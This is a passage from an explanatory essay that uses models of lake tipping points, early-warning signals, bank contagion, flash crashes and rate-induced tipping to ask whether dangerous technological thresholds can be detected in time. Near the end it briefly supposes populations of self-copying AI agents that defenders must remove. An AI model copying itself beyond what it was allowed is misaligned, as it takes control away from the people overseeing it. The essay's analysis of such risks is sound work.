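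The list came out of workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. First, 28 employees suggested 61 processes that shape the present era in a questionnaire. After four seminars on evolution, ten participants, all of whom co-wrote the paper, proposed traps in writing, and the proposals were merged and reviewed in two half-day workshops. To qualify, a trap had to start from something useful, harm human well-being around the world or be suspected of doing so in the future, and include a mechanism that makes escape harder.

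Three of the authors then rated the traps, using data, published research and their own judgement. They concluded that 12 of the 14 could already be in the last phase, though four of those might still be in the previous phase. They also judged that 83 of the 182 possible effects of one trap on another make the second trap worse. Technological autonomy was among the traps with the most such effects, worsening eight others.

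These numbers summarize the opinions of one group of like-minded experts. Experts at a different institute might have identified more or fewer traps. A phenomenon had to be hard to escape to be listed, so it's not surprising that most of the traps look hard to escape. Jørgensen and colleagues call the assessment a first step and invite others to scrutinize it. The traps are still a more useful idea than Haff's autonomy, because each one has a mechanism that somebody could try to remove.

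### The oldest precedent

Long before there were people, microbes called cyanobacteria changed the planet through a biological innovation, a kind of photosynthesis that splits water and gives off oxygen. At first the oxygen reacted with other substances almost as fast as the microbes released it. Eventually it began to build up, and according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, its concentration in the air rose from a few parts per million at most to probably about 1 percent.

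Nobody knows how long the delay was. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, think oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have appeared as early as 3.5 billion years ago, about a billion years before oxygen rose. Other estimates are much shorter. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the lasting rise to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago, and notes that the oldest fossils scientists interpret as cyanobacteria are only 1.9 billion years old. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports that oxygen did not approach its modern level until 500 to 600 million years ago.

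Oxygen harmed microbes that could not tolerate it. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* says that there is scant direct evidence of the mass extinction described in many popular accounts, although it is reasonable to infer mass mortality. Descendants of these microbes still live in places without oxygen, such as deep mud and animal guts. Oxygen also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, which may explain why ice spread almost to the equator at about that time. Organisms that could tolerate oxygen and later use it benefited, including the ancestors of animals.

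The cyanobacteria story resembles technological change in two ways besides the lack of any intention to do harm. The damage came from the waste of a very successful way of life, and the surroundings absorbed that waste for a long time. An observer could have watched cyanobacteria for millions of years and called them harmless. Similarly, the oceans and forests have absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit.

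The microbes that oxygen poisoned got nothing in return. Optimists sometimes point out that the oxygen turned out well, but animals appeared more than 1.5 billion years later. If AI or any other technology did to people what oxygen did to those microbes, a flourishing world in the distant future would not make up for it, at least from our point of view.

The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, in *Earth in Human Hands* (2016), emphasizes that humans, unlike cyanobacteria, can know what they are doing to the planet. He distinguishes planetary changes that people cause by accident from those they make deliberately, and hopes that humanity will move from accidental changes to deliberate ones. The CFC ban is a good example of a deliberate change, because chemists' discovery that the gases destroy ozone led to it. But carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising even though scientists have understood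 for decades that the gas warms the planet, so knowledge alone is not enough.

### Mirror life, an invasion in the literal sense

The harm feared from mirror life is itself a biological invasion. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and scientists think making one is at least a decade away.

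In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. The 38 authors, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, warned that immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and those of mirror bacteria would be reversed. The viruses and tiny predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to infect or digest mirror bacteria. Such bacteria could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water.

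Ecology can provide evidence about mirror bacteria as well as a comparison. Ecologists have long suspected that some introduced species do well because they leave their natural enemies behind. In 2003, Charles Mitchell and Alison Power examined 473 European plant species that had become established in the United States. On average, 84 percent fewer kinds of fungus and 24 percent fewer kinds of virus infected each species there than in Europe, and the species that had escaped more of their diseases were more often reported as harmful. A mirror bacterium might escape nearly all of its enemies at once. The argument also holds that a microbe can devastate hosts with no defences against it, and the fungus that has killed off dozens of frog species is evidence for this.

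Some of the ecological evidence is more reassuring. When scientists add ordinary bacteria to soil, their numbers usually fall, partly because predators eat them and resident microbes take the food. Mirror bacteria might escape the predators but not the competition for food. They would also find much of the world's food hard to use because it has the wrong handedness, though some simple nutrients have no handedness. They might therefore grow too slowly to spread, although slow growth would be less reassuring if nothing killed them.

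Most of this evidence comes from species that share our biochemistry, so applying it to mirror bacteria is still a large extrapolation, though a much smaller one than from rabbits to software. Researchers can investigate the disputed biological questions, such as what mirror bacteria could eat and which immune defences would still work against them, without making the organism.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risk, and UNESCO recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Much of the argument since has been about which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and some may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

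### AI's effects on the living world

AI affects the living world directly by using electricity, water and metals, but some researchers worry more about how people use it. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) study harms that come mainly from building AI into farms, factories and other systems. They describe these harms as developing in three stages. First, a few powerful companies, weak rules and secrecy create the conditions for harm. Mechanisms such as cheaper production then magnify it, and the damage appears as, for example, pollution or the loss of local knowledge.

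The oil industry is one of their case studies. Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, writing in the Taipei Times in 2021, cited an estimate that digital services could save oil producers about $150 billion a year. Cheaper production makes it profitable to extract more oil, and a count of the AI's electricity use would leave out the resulting emissions.

Schön and colleagues offer a useful guide to where to look for harms, but they don't show how large the harms are. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each case study. They say the interviews illustrate the framework but don't establish how common the problems are.

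Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered*, argues that designing AI around its users' needs is not enough, because a system can serve every user well and still damage what they all depend on. "Planet-centered" AI would treat the health and limits of ecosystems as design constraints from the start. Pérez-Ortiz considers ordinary methods fine for well-defined problems, such as turning the turbines on a wind farm to catch more wind. Drones that reduce pesticide use are harder to judge, because they may pass every field test while giving an advantage to large single-crop farms, which are the kind that need so much pesticide.

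Self-driving cars are the paper's best example because researchers have estimated the effects. One study found that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 percent on average. But people may travel further if they can work or sleep on the way, which tests of the car alone would not show. Estimates of the increase in travel range from 2 to 47 percent. If travel grows by a fraction x, total emissions become 0.79(1 + x) times what they were. They fall by 19 percent at the low end and rise by 16 percent at the high end, and the benefit disappears once travel grows by about 27 percent.

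Pérez-Ortiz ends with a claim meant to be falsifiable, that AI systems built without regard to their wider consequences are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. That may be true, but testing it would require an agreed measure of instability and a way to count the systems that reduced it. The examples support a weaker conclusion, that the wider effects can be large enough to reverse the intended effect.

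Technology can also reduce environmental impact. Tomlinson, Torrance and Ripple (2023), in *Scientists' Warning on Technology*, use an old formula in which environmental impact equals population times wealth per person times the impact of each unit of wealth. Technology largely determines the last factor. If population grows by 2 percent and wealth per person by 4 percent, the impact per unit has to fall by about 6 percent to keep the total steady. Tomlinson and colleagues think clean energy and AI might achieve reductions on that scale, but they warn against relying on technology alone.

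### Is waste heat a tenth planetary boundary?

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary, since computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. They calculate that the Earth can absorb only another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it warms by a further 0.3°C, to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit in about 6.5 years. They think uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten this to four or five years.

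The numbers don't support that. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which includes a lot of computing that has nothing to do with AI. That is 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules, or an average of 55 billion watts. The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the heat comes to

5.5 × 10¹⁰ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.0001 watts per square metre.

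Zhu and Zhu put the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which it gains heat, at 1.36 watts per square metre. That is over 12,000 times the rate at which data centres produced heat in 2025. At their 2025 rate, data centres would take about 80,000 years to produce enough heat to use up the supposed safety margin.

The argument still fails if data centres grow rapidly. Data centres would have to use about 60,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice the electricity the world now generates, for their heat to reach even 1 percent of Earth's energy imbalance. Zhu and Zhu concede that AI's heat is currently minor. Their 6.5-year countdown is a forecast of global warming that assumes no contribution from AI.

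The imbalance exists mainly because greenhouse gases stop some of the sun's heat from escaping. The underlying mistake is to treat it as mostly waste heat from human activity. All the energy that civilization uses, about 20 trillion watts, amounts to only 0.04 watts per square metre.

Data centres contribute to that because many run on fossil fuels. At the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, 485 terawatt-hours would release roughly 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If half of it stays in the air, one year's emissions trap a little more heat than the servers give off. The servers' heat soon escapes into space, but the carbon dioxide accumulates. After ten years at the same rate, the gas would have more than ten times the warming effect of the heat. The existing climate boundary already covers those emissions, so AI's electricity use is no reason to add a tenth boundary.

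## Can dangerous thresholds be found before they are crossed?

Cloudy water shows that a lake has already passed its threshold. The argument about civilization's safe limits can work as a forecast only if people can find the threshold earlier, while everything still looks healthy. Ecologists have tried to find thresholds early in lakes, first with equations and then with experiments, and since 2008 some have applied similar ideas to banks and stock markets.

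### A lake in one equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled the phosphorus in a lake with a single equation. In its simplest form it is

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, and dx/dt is how fast that amount changes over time, t. The input, a, is the phosphorus that rain washes in from farmland. The loss rate, b, is the share that leaves the water per unit of time by sinking or flowing out, so bx is the total loss. The last term is the phosphorus that comes back from the mud. It is tiny in clean water (0.01 when x is 0.1), reaches 0.5 when x is 1, and never exceeds 1.

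The lake settles where phosphorus gains and losses balance. If b is 0.55 and the input, a, rises slowly from zero, phosphorus, x, climbs gradually to about 0.34 as a reaches about 0.083. If a goes any higher, losses can no longer keep up in clear water, and x climbs to about 1.28, almost four times as much, although the input has hardly changed. Cutting the input back to 0.08 then does little, because the mud is now supplying so much phosphorus. The lake clears only when a falls below about 0.047, which is 43 percent below the level that tipped it.

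When a is between 0.047 and 0.083, the lake can be clear or cloudy depending on its history. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means that reversing a change takes more than removing its cause.

*Shallow lake economics run deep* (Wagener, 2013) distinguishes three cases by the value of b. If b is above about 0.65, the lake has no tipping point. If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake has hysteresis. If b is 0.5 or below, the lake never clears once it has tipped, even if the input stops. The table gives the thresholds that follow from the equation.

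| Loss rate (b) | Turns cloudy when a rises above | Clears when a falls below | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | No threshold | No threshold | None |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43 percent |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73 percent |
| 0.49 | 0.065 | Never | No cut is enough |

An 11 percent error in b is therefore enough to make people think they can restore a lake by cutting the input when they cannot.

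Recovery can also be slow in practice. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80 percent. According to Meyers, the water was still short of oxygen in 1981, because phosphorus kept coming out of the mud. The eight-year delay doesn't prove hysteresis, though, since the phosphorus in the mud may just have needed longer to run out.

Knowing exactly where a threshold lies can tempt people to go right up to it. Wagener calculates the best constant input for an imaginary planner who weighs farmers' gains from fertilizer against the harm to tourists and fishermen. In an example with b at 0.52, the best input is about 0.072, only 2 percent below the tipping point. The calculation leaves out storms and measurement errors, so a real planner who aimed for 0.072 and got 0.074 would push the lake past the tipping point.

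### Slowing down near the edge

Ecologists rarely know the equations that govern a lake, so they look for warning signs that don't depend on them. The main one is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a ball in a well. As the sides become shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push.

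For the lake, the rate of recovery is

r = b − 2x/(1 + x²)²,

which falls to zero at the tipping point. Slow recovery affects regular measurements in two ways. Each reading is more like the one before, because the lake has not yet got over the last disturbance. The readings also vary more widely, because disturbances pile up. If small random disturbances of typical size s keep hitting the lake, the correlation between readings one time unit apart is about e⁻ʳ, and their variance is about s²/2r. The table applies these formulas to the lake with b at 0.55.

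| Input (a) | Recovery rate (r) | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between readings | Variance compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.080 | 0.089 | 7.8 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.083 | 0.028 | 25 | 0.97 | 14 |

Most of the warning comes late. Variance grows about fourfold as the input doubles from 0.040 to 0.080, then more than triples over the last 4 percent of the way to the threshold. By then, a moderate storm could tip the lake before the input gets there.

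### The Peter Lake experiment

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the idea by changing a whole lake. Peter Lake, in Michigan, contained mostly small fish that ate zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. It also had 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 more bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, expecting bass to take over gradually. The bass bred, producing roughly 1,300 young by late August 2009. The small fish crowded together and then declined, larger zooplankton became more common, and the amount of algae fluctuated. The researchers left a neighbouring lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged for comparison.

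Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In 2009 and early 2010, its variance was at times much higher in Peter Lake than in the neighboring lake, and for weeks its recovery rate was close to zero. The two lakes had similar food webs by about August 2010, more than a year after the first signals.

The experiment shows that the signals can appear in a real ecosystem. It is weaker evidence that they give advance notice, because the researchers measured the one-year interval from the first signals to the end of the change. They write that the signals appeared "while a transition was underway", and this was the same summer as the young bass. Carpenter and colleagues also say they had created ideal conditions, since they changed the lake slowly, took measurements very frequently and had an undisturbed lake next door. They knew which lake to watch because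 they were changing it.

A later experiment at Peter Lake tested whether a warning can come early enough to help. Michael Pace and colleagues, in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), gradually fertilized the lake and stopped when the indicators passed limits set in advance. The algae soon declined, while another lake that they kept fertilizing had a large bloom. The result is encouraging, but the researchers also controlled the fertilizer and could stop it the same day. Contamin and Ellison (2009), who studied early warnings in a model lake, treat inertia, or how quickly the system responds to a change in management, as a key factor in whether a warning comes in time.

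### False alarms and missed transitions

Early-warning indicators have performed much less well on ordinary monitoring data. Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four indicators on long records from five freshwater ecosystems that had changed suddenly. Some gave a signal several years ahead, but their reliability varied and they seldom agreed. Choosing what to measure also required knowing what had driven the change.

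Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that had applied early-warning signals to real data, including data from lakes, epileptic patients and financial markets. About 68 percent reported success and only 3 percent reported failure. The reviewers distrust these results because most of the papers examined cases in which a sudden change was already known to have happened, and because journals are less likely to publish failures.

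Studying only lakes that tipped also can't show how often the signals give false alarms. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore included plankton records with and without a tipping point, from nine lakes around the world. They analysed the algae and the zooplankton in each lake separately, which gave 18 cases. Only four showed the combination of a sudden jump, two distinct states and hysteresis that the lake equation predicts. Other sudden changes had different causes, such as an equally sudden change in conditions. Most indicators did no better than chance at identifying which records were heading for a tipping point.

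One version of a machine-learning program, EWSNet, correctly identified 92 percent of the monthly records that were approaching a tipping point, but only 20 percent of those that weren't. If a government used it on 100 lakes, ten of which were going to tip, it would give about nine correct warnings and 72 false ones. Another version, trained on rescaled data, had the opposite problem and missed 88 percent of the real cases. Tuning the program to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do, might have helped, but it requires the detailed knowledge that early-warning signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

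Even better data would not make early warning signals fully reliable. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, point out that a large random shock, or conditions that change faster than a system can follow, can tip the system even if its recovery has not slowed. The same signals sometimes come before smooth, harmless changes. In some models, recovery speeds up before the transition, so variance falls and the system would look healthier to a manager.

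### How common are thresholds?

The signals are useful only where there is a tipping point to detect. Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) gathered 36 data sets containing 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems in the field responded to pressures such as fertilizer, warming and the loss of species. If thresholds were common, the responses should become more varied beyond a certain pressure, because some ecosystems would have tipped and others would not. They might also fall into two clusters. The response changed as the pressure grew in 23 data sets, but the spread of responses changed significantly in only eight. The change in spread looked like a threshold in just three of those eight, and none of the data sets had two clusters.

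Hillebrand and colleagues then ran the same tests on artificial data with thresholds built in, and found that modest random variation was enough to hide them. Thresholds are even harder to detect when the data combine ecosystems with different thresholds, like the lakes in the first table. The study is therefore stronger evidence that ecologists can't find thresholds in ordinary data than that thresholds are rare.

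Lade and colleagues (2021) replied that experiments and observations had already established thresholds in many particular ecosystems. A *Special feature* on long-term ecological data made the related point that cores of old sediment record several past reorganizations of ecosystems. The field studies that Hillebrand's group used rarely covered more than tens of generations of the organisms studied.

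In their answer, Hillebrand and colleagues agreed that thresholds exist. But they suspected that the published cases give a misleading impression, because a study that looks for a threshold and finds none is hard to publish. They also worried that a focus on tipping points makes people overlook gradual damage. (One of the group is José Montoya, the critic of the planetary boundaries.)

The two sides also disagree about whether knowing that a threshold exists helps policy-makers who don't know where it is. Lade and colleagues say that this knowledge alone can make people more careful, and cite two experiments. In one, fishers in Colombia avoided a threshold in a game about a shared resource. The other, by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in 2012, gives the claim little support. Its players, who stood in for countries negotiating over the climate, cooperated to avoid a threshold when they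 knew where it was. When its location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that a little less effort would make no difference.

Hillebrand and colleagues add that people tend to treat limits as targets. Governments often set fishing quotas near the top of the range that scientists recommend, and farmers often use as much pesticide as the rules allow. Wagener's planner does much the same. A warning about a threshold for AI or any other technology could have the same effect if companies took the official limit as permission to go that far.

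### Banks as an ecosystem

Ecologists also study how trouble spreads through networks of species. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May published a result that surprised colleagues who thought complicated ecosystems were more stable. In May's model there are S species, any two interact with probability C, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction. If each species alone would recover from a disturbance at a rate of 1, a large community is almost certainly stable when

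σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1. With σ at 0.2 and C at 0.25, for example, the limit is 100 species. Real food webs can be larger because their links aren't random, so ecologists began to ask which arrangements keep them stable.

May, Simon Levin and George Sugihara applied this question to finance in *Ecology for bankers*, published in *Nature* in February 2008, seven months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They discussed a study of Fedwire, the American interbank payment system. Of the thousands of banks that used it, 66 handled three quarters of the money. Small banks mostly dealt with these hubs rather than with one another, much as insects that visit only a few plants tend to choose ones that many other insects visit. Such a network is robust to the loss of a random member but vulnerable to the loss of a hub. They also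 noted that fisheries managers had begun to consider whole ecosystems rather than single species, while bank supervisors still concentrated on individual banks.

Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, worked with May on a more detailed account, *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). Part of its reasoning fits in one line. Suppose every bank has assets worth 1, lends a share θ of them in equal amounts to z other banks, and has capital γ, the loss it can bear. If one borrower fails and repays nothing, the lender also fails when

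θ/z > γ.

If banks lend 20 percent of their assets to other banks (θ = 0.2) and hold capital equal to 4 percent of their assets (γ = 0.04), one bank's failure spreads when each bank lends to fewer than five others. When one borrower fails, a bank with four borrowers loses 5 percent of its assets and fails too, while a bank with ten loses 2 percent and survives. But if three of those ten borrowers fail together, the bank loses 6 percent and fails, and its many links spread the losses to more banks. More connections protect banks from small shocks but can make large ones worse.

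Haldane and May also considered how losses spread between banks that have not lent to each other. A failing bank sells assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets, and nervous banks hoard cash that others need. Each bank can reduce its own risk by holding a little of every asset, but if they all do this, they own the same assets and lose money at the same time.

They recommended more capital for the most connected banks, larger reserves in good times, and barriers to stop losses from spreading, like firebreaks in a forest. Regulators adopted measures of all three kinds. International rules agreed after the crisis require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most harm. Connections with other institutions make up a fifth of the score used to identify these banks. National authorities can demand an additional reserve during a lending boom, and Britain made its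 largest banks separate ordinary accounts from investment banking. Economists had argued for several of these measures on other grounds, so the ecological models were one of several influences.

The models were much less successful at predicting which bank would fail, or when. Simulations with real data usually found that losses on loans between banks would seldom bring down many banks. In 2008, most of the damage came from falling asset prices and lenders who suddenly withdrew their money. Supervisors also lacked much of the data the models needed, because nobody had a complete record of who owed what to whom.

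The network picture explains the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank poorly. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day after the bank revealed losses on its bonds. The bank was not on the international list of systemically important banks, but the American government decided that its collapse threatened the whole financial system and protected every depositor. Other banks held similar bonds, and their customers could read the same alarming messages on their phones. Depositors who know that others may withdraw their money have a reason to withdraw first, whereas species in a food web do not reason about what other species will do.

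Early-warning signals have not clearly worked for financial crashes either. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined major crashes in share prices over the past century. Variance had risen beforehand, but correlation between successive prices had not, so they concluded that the crashes were probably not tipping points like those in lakes. Rising variance may still be a useful sign of danger, though markets also have many volatile periods that don't end in a crash.

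### A "machine ecology" in the stock market

The physicist Neil Johnson warned, in a commentary published with Haldane and May's paper, that proposing policy by analogy is risky. Two years later, he and his colleagues made an ecological comparison themselves in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes, which they defined as a price moving in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changing by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or about 14 per trading day.

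A person needs up to about a second to notice a danger and react. Johnson and colleagues report that the statistical pattern of the events changed at around this duration, and that very short events were especially common. They explain this with a model in which many trading programs share a small number of strategies. When most of the programs use the same strategy, they buy or sell together and the price moves sharply. People have more varied ideas and can step in during a slower event, which dampens it.

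Human reaction time is an unusual threshold, because psychologists could have measured it before anyone built a trading program. It is less certain that an "ecology" of competing programs caused the events, because Johnson and colleagues had prices but could not see which programs were trading or what strategies they used. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), studied similar events and mostly blamed a particular type of order, which let a trader use up all the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, a single large order and a badly designed rule could cause a crash without many competing machines. Johnson's group also found that the events became more frequent around the 2008 crisis, but fear among traders could have caused both the events and the crisis.

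Most of these events also lacked hysteresis. Even in the much larger "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Prices in an important futures market began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading for just five seconds. Nobody can pause a lake in this way. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares, and they did not need to know where any tipping point was to do so.

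### What would a technological society have to measure?

Bertolami and Nyström list AI, the steam engine and the smartphone as examples of technological tipping points. If they mean the moment when a product suddenly becomes popular, researchers can find it in sales figures. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many small AI harms wear down a society. That threshold is much harder to find because nobody has yet specified which quantity would suddenly jump.

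One could begin with something narrower, such as electronic payments. In the lake equation, x could stand for the share of payments that fail, a for new faults and attacks, and b for the speed of repair. The last term would be the failures that earlier failures cause, for example when customers who can't pay by card empty the cash machines. Engineers can count faults and time repairs fairly easily, but the feedback is hard to measure before a crisis. When x is 0.1 in the lake, the mud returns less than a fifth as much phosphorus as the lake loses. A researcher who had only seen clean lakes might leave the mud out of the equation and conclude that there was no threshold.

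Drills and simulations could help to estimate that feedback. The alternative is to look for critical slowing down, which would require a long record of shocks and recoveries. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company said that 97 percent of the affected systems were working again within a week. This is the right kind of measurement, but a single recovery can't show whether recovery is slowing.

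A rough calculation shows how many measurements would be enough. In the lake, the correlation between readings rises from 0.68 to 0.91 as the input goes from about half its critical level to nearly that level. With 30 readings from each period, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 200 readings from each, it is almost four times. A payment network that records its performance every hour might collect that many quickly. Collecting that many readings of public trust, which survey companies may ask about once a year, would take centuries, and the technology would have changed completely in the meantime.

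Comparisons would help rule out other explanations, as the second lake did for Peter Lake. If hospitals that rely heavily on one AI service began to recover more slowly from outages than similar hospitals that don't, the service would be a plausible cause. Nobody could make this comparison for a worldwide threshold. Populations of self-copying AI agents may be an easier case, since researchers could estimate their threshold from how fast the agents copy themselves and how fast defenders remove them.

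Even a good set of measurements would need to be tested on future events. Regulators could choose their indicators and alarm levels in advance, as Pace and colleagues did, and publish every warning when they issue it. After a few dozen serious outages, anyone could count how many had followed a warning, how many had come without one, and how many warnings had been false alarms.

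## Does the danger depend on speed relative to adaptation?

A lake shifts to a different state when its fertilizer input passes a certain level, however slowly the input rises. Other systems can survive a change if it comes slowly but shift to a different state if the same change comes fast, which scientists call rate-induced tipping. If societies behave like these systems, there may be no specific level of AI or biotechnology that is dangerous, and the danger would depend on whether people adapt as fast as the technology changes.

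### A model with no dangerous level

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give a simple example:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

Here x is the state of the system, λ represents outside conditions, and μ is a fixed positive number. When λ is constant, the system has a resting point at x = −λ − √μ, to which it returns after a small disturbance. It also has a point of no return at x = −λ + √μ, beyond which x grows without limit. When λ rises, both points move but stay the same distance apart, so the system is equally resilient at every level of λ.

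Now suppose that λ rises at a steady rate r. Substituting y = x + λ, which measures where the system is relative to the moving conditions, gives

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

If r is less than μ, y settles at −√(μ − r), and the system trails its resting point by a constant distance for as long as λ rises. If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is always positive, so the system falls further behind until it passes the point of no return. If λ stops rising before then, the system returns to rest. The table shows results for μ = 1 when the system starts at its resting point.

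| Speed of change (r) | How far the system trails | Total change in λ before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.29 | Never reached |
| 0.9 | Settles at 0.68 | Never reached |
| 1.1 | Keeps growing | 8.8 |
| 2 | Keeps growing | 3.1 |
| 5 | Keeps growing | 2.3 |

A total change of 10 is therefore harmless at a speed of 0.9 but ruinous at 1.1. A total change of less than 2 is harmless at any speed.

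In the picture of a ball resting in a well, if someone drags the well sideways slowly, the ball stays near the bottom because it has time to recover from each small movement before the next, but if they jerk the well, the ball ends up outside. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes rate-induced tipping in much the same way, as a fast shift of the whole landscape while the system stays roughly where it was.

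Ashwin and colleagues also give a rule of thumb. A system lags behind its moving resting point by roughly the speed of that point divided by the system's recovery rate, and the system tips if the lag is more than it can tolerate. People who say technology is outrunning society usually compare the two speeds but leave out the tolerance.

Comparing the speed of change with the speed of adaptation can also mislead. In *When very slow is too fast*, Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel (2019) studied a standard predator-prey model with a steadily worsening habitat. Both populations could collapse even when the habitat changed more slowly than the slowest process in the model. According to Ashwin and colleagues, slow change can be dangerous when a small change in conditions moves the system's resting point a long way.

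Speed can also protect a system. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, note that a system can cross an ordinary threshold unharmed if it returns quickly enough. They demonstrate rate-induced tipping in models of an ecosystem, the ocean's circulation and a power grid. The evidence is still mostly mathematical, and Vanselow and colleagues leave open whether sudden changes in real ecosystems result mainly from the speed of change or from its size.

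### How fast can living things adapt?

Evolutionary biologists have worked out a speed limit of their own. Suppose that the best date for a bird to lay its eggs moves by k each generation as the climate warms. Natural selection pulls the population along behind it, but the average bird always lags, and the further it lags the fewer of its young survive. In a simple version of a model that Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published in 1993, the fastest change the population can track is

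k = G√(2R/V),

where G is the heritable variation in laying dates, R is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population, and V is how forgiving the environment is of a wrong date. Surprisingly, a more forgiving environment lowers the limit. It lets birds survive a larger lag, but it also weakens the selection that makes them catch up, and the second effect is stronger.

With plausible values (G = 0.3, R = 0.5 and V = 20, in units where the standard deviation of laying dates is 1), the limit is about 7 percent of a standard deviation per generation. If that standard deviation is six days, the birds can track a shift of less than half a day per generation. Reinhard Bürger and Lynch found in 1995 that chance events in small populations can lower the limit considerably. *Adaptation of a population to a changing environment* (2019) finds that a population risks extinction even where it could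 survive for a long time with a constant lag, probably because its numbers fall as the lag grows.

A threatened population sometimes survives because it adapts in time, which is called evolutionary rescue. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) describes its typical course as a U-shaped curve, in which numbers fall and then recover. In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested evolutionary rescue by putting hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes into salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. Some recovered within 25 generations, but populations below a certain size rarely did, since they were unlikely to contain any resistant cells.

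Two years later, Bell and Gonzalez made the yeast's surroundings saltier at three different rates. Some populations were isolated, some exchanged cells with their neighbours, and some exchanged cells with the whole group. Gradual worsening and exchange between neighbours helped the yeast adapt. When the experimenters then raised the salt abruptly, the number of populations that survived depended on how fast conditions had worsened before and how much the populations had mixed.

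In a 2013 experiment with bacteria and an antibiotic, Heather Lindsey and colleagues found one reason why the speed of change matters. Some resistant types need several mutations, which appear one after another, and each intermediate type has to survive long enough to produce the next. When the dose rose quickly, it killed the intermediates. A slower rise gave the bacteria more chances to adapt and also allowed them to evolve some resistant types that they could not reach under a rapid rise.

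Genetic variation also helps evolutionary rescue. *Hybridization facilitates evolutionary rescue* reports experiments with hybrid yeast, which starts with more genetic variety than its parent species. Direct evidence of rescue is scarce outside the laboratory. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains that, to demonstrate it, biologists would have to follow many populations for many generations and rule out the possibility that conditions had improved.

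### What does the adapting in a society?

A yeast population adapts when most of its cells die and the few resistant ones multiply. An economy sometimes adapts this way, as when badly run firms go bankrupt and better ones take their customers. But a society would not have adapted well if most of its people or hospitals had to fail before things improved, even if it recovered completely.

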